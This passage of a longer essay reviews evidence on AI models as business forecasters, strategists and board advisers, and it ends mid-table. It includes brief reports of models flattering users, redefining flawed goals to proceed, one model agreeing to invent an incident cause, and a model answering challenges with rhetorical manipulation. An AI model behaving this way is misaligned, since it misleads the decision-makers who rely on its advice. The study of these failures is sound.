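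A machine can reduce this problem by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Alexander knows of at least one company that attempts something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works. Testing it in the real world is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if a board had made a purchase it declined. The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game about building a civilisation, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success there would be encouraging, but the game's rules are fixed, so the results may not carry over to institutions whose competitors change their plans.

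The forecasting results are strong evidence about the questions that surround a high-level decision. They are much weaker evidence about the decision itself.

### Choosing within a game

Business simulations test decisions more directly, because players see the results of each choice. An early example was a game that simulated the American car industry. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment with 344 participants. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, they were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. They set strategy year by year and tried to raise their company's value without being fired by a virtual board.

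OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the human participants on most measures, including market share and profitability. But it coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner. The final comparison included only four people, the top two students and two executives, according to the researchers' own account, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

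A more careful experiment uses Back Bay Battery, a long-standing business school teaching simulation. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compares the results of 34 language models with those of 249 MBA students playing it for the first time.

The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, about 80% of sales come from an established kind of battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Every year the player sets a sales forecast and a price for each product and divides a small research budget among possible improvements. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into the old business. Supercapacitors need several years of steady investment before customers want them. The best players usually keep the old business profitable while investing early, but modestly, in the new one. Players lose the job if they lose money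 three years in a row or miss sales forecasts too badly.

The researchers changed every name in the game Back Bay Battery before giving it to the models. Four of the six models they questioned could explain how to win the original game, but none produced useful information about the disguised version.

The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. The models of 2022 and 2023 did badly. Several models in use by early 2025, including OpenAI's small o3-mini, beat the students' average. But the leading models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than both the students and the models that had beaten them.

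The newer models earned high profits from the old business and neglected the new one. GPT-5's explanations included a plan to pause all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off.

Whether this was bad judgement depends partly on what the company wanted. The researchers told the models only to make the year's strategic decisions, without saying whether profit or growth mattered more. Profit makes up a third of the combined score, so an owner who mainly wanted cash might have preferred GPT-5. But when Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still trailed the best results from the original instructions.

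The same change of wording led o3-mini, which had ranked first, to spend too much on the new technology, lose money, and be dismissed from the game early. A company would have reason to worry about a machine whose strategy depends so heavily on one sentence in its instructions. The test included no models from 2026, so newer ones may have overcome both weaknesses.

Csaszar and colleagues raise the more general objection that a simulation has known payoffs, because its designers decide in advance which strategies succeed, whereas nobody decides this for a real market. However, the players in the battery game did not know the payoffs, so they still had to reason under uncertainty. The designers have to know the payoffs in order to score the players.

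The objection is still partly right, because the game's payoffs reflect its designers' own theory of business. One designer, Clayton Christensen, became famous for arguing that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies, and the game rewards players who act on that view. The students had an advantage because they were taking a course that covered his subject. In real markets, many promising technologies never find customers, and a manager who refuses to invest in them is often right.

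### Judging a board by its discussion

In another experiment, a group of AI agents discussed a business case as a board of directors. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, a summary of research at INSEAD and Wharton, reports that evaluators compared this board with human groups on eight criteria. The AI board did significantly better on the quality of its decision, its use of evidence, the inclusion of its members and its plans for carrying the decision out. The human groups lost focus, revisited the same decisions and overlooked data. The evaluators also found that the AI board lacked empathy and did little to build trust.

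The result is believable, and many directors will recognise the description of the human meetings. But the evaluators judged how well each board discussed a case, and no company carried out the decisions to see whether they worked. People can easily mistake a well-presented recommendation for a correct one. Allen and McDonald describe an earlier experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which some consultants used GPT-4 on a case that was too hard for it. Those consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues who worked without it, yet their write-ups received higher marks.

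The summary also cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom believed that AI could offer better advice than at least one of their directors. This is a low standard, because the AI only has to give better advice than the weakest director on the board.

### Running an organisation over time

A chief executive also has to weigh advice from people who disagree and deal with the results of earlier decisions. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, which tests whether models can do this in 13 scenarios involving seven invented companies. In each scenario, a model receives the company's finances, a record of earlier decisions and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It then decides how much money to move between divisions, and a program scores the plan against rules the researchers wrote.

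In one test case, a company has about eight months of cash and debt of 3.1 times its yearly earnings. The marketing chief wants to shift 20 to 25% of the company's resources into a fast-growing division before the opportunity passes. The finance chief warns that a large shift could alarm the lenders, and the technology chief says the division cannot yet absorb more than six percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% of the resources and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, in effect adopting the marketing chief's view, and scored 54. Two other models moved only 6 or 7%, which was too timid under the scoring rules.

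The five models produced 65 plans, and 60 of them obeyed the financial constraints. The most common failure was excess caution, which appeared in 21 plans. Ten plans were inconsistent with the company's earlier decisions, sometimes because the model treated each round as a new problem and reversed its own investments. In one scenario, a shock wiped out 35% of a growing division's market, but Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly changed its strategy because it still rated the division's long-term potential highly.

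These failures resemble those of human executives, who also follow a persuasive colleague or refuse to abandon a failing project. No people took the test, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. All five models were small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. The verdict on caution also depends on the researchers' rules. They based these partly on McKinsey's finding that companies that moved more capital between divisions created more value, but that may be because successful companies have more money to move. Dai and colleagues have identified errors worth looking for, but their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

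Some evidence suggests that newer models may be no better than older ones at learning from experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had AI agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from about a year earlier, but only because they started better, and Epoch found no sign that the ability to learn during play had improved. This matters more for a chief executive than for a forecaster, since much of what an executive knows about a company comes from having worked there. An institution might compensate by keeping detailed records for the machine to read, though the models in CEO-Bench had such records and sometimes ignored them.

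Trials with real customers are the most realistic evidence. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and dealt with unusual requests, but it sold goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Today's models are several generations newer and might well run the shop at a profit. But running a shop is much simpler than merging two manufacturers, which involves dealing with unions, regulators and employees who fear for their jobs.

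The Boston Consulting Group's Henderson Institute makes a related criticism, that all the studies it knows of took place in artificial conditions. Real executives face problems that nobody has framed for them, often with missing or inaccurate data. In the tournament, the battery game and CEO-Bench, researchers had already chosen the question and collected the information. Human staff could do the same for a machine in a real institution, but whoever chooses to ask "which competitor should we buy?" rather than "should we leave this market?" has already made much of the decision.

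### Prediction and new theories

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg object that strategy isn't mainly prediction. They argue that people can form a theory that existing data don't support and then look for evidence. In a passage quoted by Allen and McDonald, they call AI "largely backward-looking and imitative". Their best-known example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900 many experts thought powered flight impractical, and a machine trained on the writing of the time would probably have agreed. The brothers broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and ran experiments on each.

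A forecast that everyone shares is rarely worth much to a company. If every bidder's software values a competitor at $12 billion, the price will rise to about $12 billion, and the buyer will gain only if it knows or believes something that the others don't. Csaszar and colleagues accept part of this. They think good forecasts may become a commodity, and that companies will then compete on their private data, the questions they ask and how quickly they act.

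They also point out that the models ranked their thirty ventures well even though the ventures were new. A machine may therefore be able to judge a new idea without having invented it. They do not claim to have refuted the objection, since a consumer gadget with a 500-word summary may be new only in its details.

GPT-5 and its contemporaries preferred the old battery business, which looks like the backward-looking habit that Felin and Holweg describe. But earlier language models, which also learned from past text, invested in the new technology and beat the students, so the habit can't be an unavoidable result of learning from past text. It may come from how developers trained the newer models.

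Machines now appear able to produce new ideas. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to doubt language models could forecast well because they seemed unable to produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but he changed his mind after they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the mathematical results don't depend on his opinion.

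A computer can check a mathematical proof but not a business strategy. A machine could propose a hundred theories about the battery market in an afternoon, perhaps including one in which today's factories are worthless by 2032, but a company would have to bet on a theory and wait to find out whether it was right. The hard part is choosing which theory to fund, and no experiment has compared executives with machines at that. The Wright brothers ignored the evidence and were right, but their example makes people look better at this choice than they are, because most inventors who ignored the evidence were wrong and have been forgotten.

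Human and AI forecasters can both do badly when the future departs from the past, as their forecasts of AI show. Alexander writes that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As one example, he reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

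## What happens when executives take advice from a machine

Many institutions would rather combine executives and machines than choose between them. If a machine forecasts better than the directors, but the directors know more about the company, the machine can recommend and the directors decide. How much this arrangement benefits from both strengths depends on how well the directors can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct answers.

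### When review helps

Suppose the machine is right with probability m. A reviewer, such as a board, corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

accuracy with review = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d

Without review, accuracy would be m. Review therefore helps only if the errors it corrects, (1 − m)d, outnumber the correct answers it spoils, mf. That is the same as requiring

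d/f > m/(1 − m)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for each wrong one. The best model in the Kickstarter tournament put 79% of pairs in the right order, or about 3.8 correct answers per error. To improve on it, a reviewer would have to be more than 3.8 times as likely to override an error as to override a correct answer. The required ratio rises as the machine gets better, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 9.

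A board that overrides the machine whenever they disagree is making every decision itself. If the board's own judgment is right 67% of the time, its final decisions will be too, however accurate the machine is. A less accurate board can improve on the machine's decisions only by overriding selectively, when it has a specific reason to know better. For example, the directors may have heard that the competitor's best engineers are about to resign.

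The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. It treats all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the time that review takes. It also holds d and f fixed, although a reviewer may grow careless as the machine improves. It compares review with the machine working alone, not with the board deciding unaided.

### Experiments on people working with AI

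The Kickstarter tournament's hybrid teams did no better than the best model, but the people and models in them never worked together. Csaszar and colleagues merged the best investor's ranking with the best model's afterwards. The merged ranking correlated at 0.67 with the actual results, compared with 0.74 for the model alone, because averaging pulled the stronger ranking towards the weaker one. The investor never saw the model's reasons, so could not override it selectively.

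The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check can add more error than it removes when a machine is already much better than people at a well-defined task. They say this may not hold where information is richer, so the warning applies better to drawing up a shortlist than to approving a purchase.

In many other experiments, people worked directly with a machine. The largest review of these is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which follows up the same researchers' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. There was some reason to think the problem was fading, because *Confirmation bias*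 (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

The 2026 results suggest that the problem has not faded. They cover generative AI, which produces text or images, and draw 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If results follow a bell curve, an average combined result would beat only about 36% of the better party's solo results.

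That benchmark is slightly too strict, since it picks whichever party scored higher after the fact, and the winner may have been lucky. The results also varied enormously between experiments. AI agents did almost all of the searching and reading, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But a fluke is unlikely, because the two analyses share almost no studies and reached the same conclusion.

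Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only suggestive, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For the manufacturer, dividing the work would mean letting the machine estimate demand for batteries while the board judges whether the two workforces can merge. The board would then spend its time on what it knows best instead of second-guessing the forecast.

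### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured something close to d and f. They gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

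In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Some who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong answer, so the ratio of d to f was at most 2.8. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

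In another experiment, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants corrected 37.1% of the chatbot's errors and overrode 7.8% of its correct answers, a ratio of about 4.8. The table applies both sets of figures to more accurate machines. It also includes the more discerning version of the invented board from the acquisitions example.

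| Reviewer | d | f | d/f | Accuracy if the machine is right 79% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without pay or feedback | at most 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 | 77.5% | 85.5% |
| Participants with pay and feedback | 37.1% | 7.8% | 4.8 | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| Invented board | 50% | 10% | 5 | 81.6% | 86% |

With the less accurate machine, the paid participants and the invented board would help slightly. All three reviewers would make the better machine worse.

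Directors may do better than these participants, who were solving puzzles in a university laboratory or online. A board has months, expert staff and a lot to lose. Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. But the paid participants learned within seconds whether each answer was right, which no board does. Participants who were instead limited to 30 seconds per puzzle corrected only 6.2% of the chatbot's errors.

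The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, and people may check a more reliable machine less carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this loss of vigilance as one way human reviewers fail. If it is common, the table makes all three reviewers look better than they are.

### Losing the option of not knowing

A board that doesn't yet know enough to buy or refuse can also decline to answer, and wait a year or pay for another study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers them an answer.

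In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

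In the next experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong, so the drop in accuracy shows little by itself. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because participants had no better grounds for their answers than before.

Putting money at stake made participants with AI slightly more willing to decline questions. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. Those without AI declined 41%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, and participants with no money at stake declined only 1%.

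Deciding on a takeover is very different from answering a question about a film with ten cents at stake, and directors have a legal duty to inform themselves. But if a board can always get a price from a machine, it could still stop asking whether it knows enough to set one.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The study covered only one company's shares, so the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if the price had risen sharply. Still, finance chiefs are already far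 too confident in their market forecasts, so advice that makes them more confident is harmful.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have also documented the opposite tendency, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. They found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often avoid it, even when it is more accurate than they are. In the formula, automation bias lowers d because the reviewer misses errors, and algorithm aversion raises f because the reviewer rejects good advice.

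People do not seem to have a fixed attitude to machines. Shaw and Nave point to later research in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Whether people can see the machine's mistakes probably matters most. Automation bias is likely when the answer sounds confident, time is short and the subject is unfamiliar. Aversion is likely after an obvious error, especially if people had already formed their own opinion.

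The results of high-level decisions take years to appear, so a board might follow a machine's advice for a long time without seeing it fail. One notoriously bad purchase might then lead the directors to abandon the machine, even if human advisers would have made more such mistakes.

Feedback does not always cause aversion, though. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who received pay and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for those who received neither. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% against 88%. Unlike a board that hears only about disasters, they could see the chatbot's successes as well as its failures.

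### Advice slanted towards the person who asks

A reviewer catches a machine's mistakes most easily when they differ from the reviewer's own. Language models can undermine this by agreeing with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers tune models on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that confirm their views. A chief executive who hints at wanting to buy a competitor may therefore receive a strong case for buying it and mistake that for independent support. The machine would then be wrong in the same cases as the chief executive, and d would be close to zero.

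*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* describes a small test of this on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers planted a flaw in each of three business problems.

- A company with a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude objected.
- Leaders wanted half of a firm's bottle customers to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed at 100% of their current level. Claude and Gemini objected. GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to redefine the goals so that it could carry on, and DeepSeek complied.
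- A manager told the model to invent a cause for an incident in order to meet a customer's deadline. Only DeepSeek complied.

Twelve answers are far too few to rank the models, and newer models may behave differently. But most of the models refused to lie, while three of the four accepted a goal that was merely foolish. A board will probably bring its adviser a foolish goal more often than it will ask for a forged report.

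The same researchers tested how vague instructions affect models' advice. They wrote 30 management problems, each with three ambiguities, and asked management experts to clear these up. Gemini gave advice on the original, partly clarified and fully clarified versions, and another model scored the advice from 1 to 5. Clarifying everything raised the average score for respecting the problem's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53, but did not significantly change the score for how ready the advice was to use.

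In one problem, a product launch depended on the outcome of a safety summit, but the instructions didn't say what that outcome was. Gemini guessed it and used the guess to support its recommendation. Directors who read such advice cannot tell from how well it is written whether it is based on facts.

Questioning the machine may not expose the problem. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports on an experiment with 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants. When they challenged the model's analysis, it responded with more arguments and appeals to emotion instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it also gave them large amounts of data they hadn't requested.

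The experiment suggests that asking a model to confirm its answer is a poor way to check it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went too far when she told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". As the writer Stephen Downes points out, the model was the GPT-4 of 2023, and the business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model could reasonably defend its own.

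A model can also be both sycophantic and stubborn. It may accept the chief executive's mistaken goal and then vigorously defend the analysis it built on that goal.

### What a good adviser would do

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which proposes a passage for such documents. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative.

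The draft describes the machine as a "thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should ask for missing facts before giving advice and suggest options the person has overlooked. When a decision is unusually consequential, it should say so and ask whether the person ought to be making it quickly, alone or with only the information at hand. It may mention biases, but as ones anyone in that position might have. If it raises an ethical concern the person didn't ask about, it should do so openly rather than disguise it as part of the answer. If it disagrees, it should say so directly, explain why and then help anyway, unless the request is harmful.

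The author tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared their answers with examples of ideal ones. In the first, the head of an AI company asks what to do after its safety staff recommend a pause because they cannot rule out that a new model is deceptive. Rivals are reportedly close behind and not pausing. The author wanted the adviser to suggest alternatives, such as a 90-day pause with clear conditions for resuming, and to ask what evidence would ever persuade the company to stop. The adviser should also have pointed out that a company's belief that its safety culture is better than its rivals' is self-serving and hard to check. The models mostly produced detailed strategic analysis and rarely mentioned biases or questioned how the company was making the decision.

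The models had similar trouble advising an executive who was about to divide computing power among four teams that would each lobby for more. They gave firm opinions on the allocation but didn't address whether a lobbying session was a sensible way to decide it. They did somewhat better with a senator's aide who was choosing health bills to promote. A couple of them mentioned, but only in passing, that a bill on pandemic preparedness could do a great deal of good even though it would win few votes. The author found their answers to a product manager considering a career change acceptable.

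One person wrote the scenarios, the ideal answers and the verdicts, so this is an illustration more than a test. The draft's instruction not to question the framing if the user would find that frustrating is also a weakness, because a chief executive set on a purchase is the kind of user who would be frustrated. The draft partly makes up for this by giving the machine more reason to speak up as the stakes rise. When the machine volunteers ethical concerns, they also reflect values largely set by the company that sells it.

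### Keeping disagreement alive

An institution can change how it uses its current advisers without waiting for better ones. Directors could each write down a price and a level of confidence before they see the machine's figures. This would help them notice a disagreement and remember that they had been unsure. Their staff could also ask the machine twice, once as if the chief executive favoured the purchase and once as if the chief executive opposed it. If the recommendation changes with the wording, the board should give it little weight.

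The directors can use a second model to make the opposite case, but that model should come from a different developer. In the Kickstarter tournament, the rankings from most versions of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, so consulting a second version would have added little. The directors should also still talk to each other, like the Nvidia forecasters who improved.

These precautions follow from the experiments, but the experiments didn't test them on boards. They also take time, and a chief executive who wants a quick approval can easily skip them.

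### Keeping review that lowers accuracy

Review can be worth keeping even if it leads to more mistakes, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a machine proposes 100 acquisitions, of which 90 are sound. If the company follows it every time, it makes ten bad purchases. If the invented board reviews the proposals, it stops five of the bad ones but also rejects nine good ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. Now suppose a bad purchase costs $3 billion and a missed good one costs $500 million. Without the board, the company loses $30 billion. With the board, it loses $15 billion on bad purchases and $4.5 billion on missed good ones, or $19.5 billion in total.

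In general, d/f must exceed m/(1 − m) multiplied by the cost of wrongly overriding the machine and divided by the cost of letting an error through. In this example, that threshold falls from 9 to 1.5 (9 × 0.5/3). Even the puzzle-solvers who had no pay or feedback might exceed it, with a ratio of up to 2.8, though a reviewer who rejected proposals at random would not. In other cases, a wrong override could cost more than a missed error, for example if a failing bank's board turned down a sound rescue merger.

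Another reason to keep people involved is to maintain their skills. Shaw and Nave cite research finding that doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies could become worse at diagnosis without it. Executives who only approve a machine's recommendations may likewise lose the ability to notice a bad one, or to take over if the system fails. Shareholders may also want a person to make the decision, regardless of how that affects average results.

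These arguments support review only if it catches expensive errors. A board that approves everything catches none, so its d is zero, and it may do harm by making others believe that someone has checked. People are probably better at spotting a bid that is ten times too high than one that is a tenth too high, but the experiments on puzzles and film questions didn't test this. If so, a board could accept the machine's judgement on ordinary matters and keep its veto for commitments that could ruin the company. It would then overrule few correct decisions but get little practice at using the veto.

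## Who really decides when a machine advises

A board that accepts a machine's judgement on ordinary matters and saves its veto for ruinous ones still has the right to decide everything, but it controls much less. This matters for the fourth premise, that machines serve the institution's aims. Advice shaped by slightly different aims does little harm if the directors can spot the slant and correct it. If they can't, the company follows the slanted advice, and the board's approval doesn't change the outcome.

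### Approving what nobody can check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people with formal authority, the right to decide, often lack real authority, or actual control over decisions. For example, top executives may dominate the board that supervises them, and then approve whatever their own divisions propose.

Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a superior and a subordinate who both investigate possible projects. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she learns nothing, she accepts his proposal, because some of the alternatives are disastrous and she can't tell which. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

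The same thing can happen with a machine in the subordinate's place. Suppose a chief executive receives 100 recommendations a year and has time to investigate 20. She makes her own choice in those 20 cases and approves the other 80 unchecked. Each project she picks earns $10 million. The machine's objective differs slightly from hers, so the projects it recommends earn $9 million on average. The company makes (20 × $10 million) + (80 × $9 million) = $920 million. If the machine had decided all 100 cases, the company would have made $900 million, so her right to decide is worth only $20 million a year, before counting the cost of her time.

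If the machine's favourites earned only $5 million each, her right to decide would raise the company's earnings from $500 million to $600 million. But the company would still miss out on $400 million in the 80 cases she couldn't check.

Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains control when the superior is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, and when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. A board of ten directors with forty studies to read by Friday meets all three conditions.

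They also argued that deliberately handing over authority makes a subordinate work harder, because one who expects the boss to overrule him has little reason to look for good projects. Software doesn't work less when a board rejects its advice, so this benefit largely disappears with a machine. The remaining benefit is the executive time that delegation saves.

Executives can sometimes reject a recommendation they can't judge. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who fears one disastrous project can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that project out with evidence she can verify. The manufacturer's directors may not know whether $12 billion is the right price for the competitor, but they could still demand proof that the company would survive if battery sales fell by half, and have accountants check the loan terms and cash figures.

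### When aims are close

Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a superior does better to let a better-informed subordinate decide than to ask him for advice, as long as the difference between their aims is small relative to the superior's uncertainty.

Suppose the right price for the competitor could be anything from $10 billion to $14 billion, with every figure equally likely. An adviser knows the right price but always wants to pay $400 million more. If the board lets him decide, the bid will be $400 million too high.

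If the board asks him for the figure instead, it will expect him to exaggerate and will adjust his answer downward. He will expect that and exaggerate further, until exact figures mean nothing. In the standard mathematical treatment, the most he can credibly tell the board is whether the right price is above or below $11.2 billion. The board then bids the middle of that range, either $10.6 billion or $12.6 billion, with a typical error of about $700 million. Letting him decide is better until his bias reaches about $1.15 billion. Beyond that, the board would do better to ignore him and bid $12 billion.

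Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the two parties' aims conflict severely. That counts against letting a machine choose a bid that the board may then veto. But *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which a veto is better if it stops the subordinate from proposing bad projects that he would carry out under full delegation, and if such projects are common enough.

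Both results assume a subordinate who anticipates how the superior will react, which a machine may not do. If software adds $400 million to every valuation and never adapts to the board's corrections, the directors can subtract $400 million and bid the right price, so advice is better than delegation. But software trained on which recommendations boards approved might learn to exaggerate, much as the human adviser does. A veto would likewise deter bad proposals only if the software had learned or been told to avoid them.

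Correcting a steady bias also requires knowing its size. A bank can estimate the bias in its credit software from thousands of repaid and unpaid loans. A company that buys a large competitor once a decade has almost no past deals from which to estimate the bias in an AI's advice on acquisitions.

### Why a firm might keep the weaker decision-maker

In 2020, the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans added an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. They showed that a firm may do best to leave a decision with a person even when the machine's choices fit the firm's aims more closely, because having the final say gives people a reason to investigate, and they may stop if the machine can overrule them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

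Suppose a machine makes the right choice 80% of the time, and a division manager who hasn't investigated makes it 60% of the time. If the manager investigates, she finds facts the machine lacks, and anyone with those facts is right 95% of the time.

- If the manager decides, she investigates 70% of cases and follows the machine in the rest. She is right in 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5% of cases.
- If the machine decides, she investigates only 20% of cases and passes on what she finds. The machine is right in 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 80 = 83% of cases.

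The firm should leave the decision with the manager if her aims are close enough to its own. If she sometimes used what she learned to favour her own career, and so made the right choice in only 80% of the cases she investigated, the overall share of correct decisions would fall to 80%. The firm would then do better to let the machine decide.

People have little reason to check an adviser that is nearly always right, so the model also implies that a firm may spend less on making its AI reliable, or even choose a biased one, to get people to make an effort. Few firms would buy a worse system on purpose, and firms have other ways to motivate people, such as paying managers for the facts they find. The argument also depends on people finding things that the machine can't, which a manager could probably do over dinner with a competitor's engineers but probably not by rereading the published accounts.

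Other models support giving AI the final decision. The economists Daniel Ferreira and Jin Li cite one by Zhong (2025), which compares the errors a final decision-maker corrects with the new ones it introduces. In that model, AI is typically the best final decision-maker.

### A private adviser for the chief executive

A chief executive also answers to a board, and having a machine to consult may change what she tells the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models this relationship. It cites a large survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, and chief executives used it more often than their colleagues.

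The model builds on Garicano's hierarchy, in which workers pass up the problems they can't solve. A chief executive with knowledge z makes an effort to find a deal of difficulty x. Each variable is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. She assesses the deal correctly if x is no greater than z, which happens half the time. She then checks her assessment and learns whether it was right, but the board doesn't find out.

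If she was wrong, she can ask the board for help. The directors can solve any problem, but helping her takes them away from other duties. In the example Ferreira and Li use for their diagrams, the lost time destroys the value of the result 40% of the time, so asking the board succeeds in the other 60% of cases.

Asking also reveals that she failed. A chief executive who has failed once has a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem by herself, while an unknown replacement has a one-in-two chance. The board would therefore gain by replacing her, and an independent board will do so. She has to weigh the bonus she earns if the deal succeeds, w, against the value she places on keeping her job, B. If π is the chance that the board is independent enough to dismiss her, she asks for help only if

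0.6w ≥ πB

A very independent board may therefore never hear about the problems it could solve, so the shareholders in the example choose a board that would dismiss a failing chief executive only half the time.

In the model, AI can be a tool or a coworker. As a tool, it extends the chief executive's knowledge, so she solves a problem if x is at most αz. With α = 1.5, she solves two-thirds of problems instead of half. As a coworker, it works alone and solves a problem if x is at most √κ. With κ = 0.2, it can solve about 45% of all problems (√0.2 ≈ 0.45), but only 20% of those she failed to solve, because those are harder on average.

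The chief executive can consult the AI coworker without telling anyone. If she does, she has a 20% chance of earning her bonus and no risk of exposing her failure. She now asks the board only if 0.6w ≥ 0.2w + πB, or

0.4w ≥ πB

The shareholders choose a friendlier board to keep her talking. This makes her job safer, so they can pay her less for the same effort. With a lower bonus, she gains less from the board's help, which gives the shareholders a reason to make the board even friendlier. The table shows where this settles when we put the example's values into Ferreira and Li's equations.

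| AI available to the chief executive | Bonus, as a share of a successful deal's value | Chance that the board would dismiss her after a failure | Overall chance of dismissal | Firm's value (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 50% | 25% | 100 |
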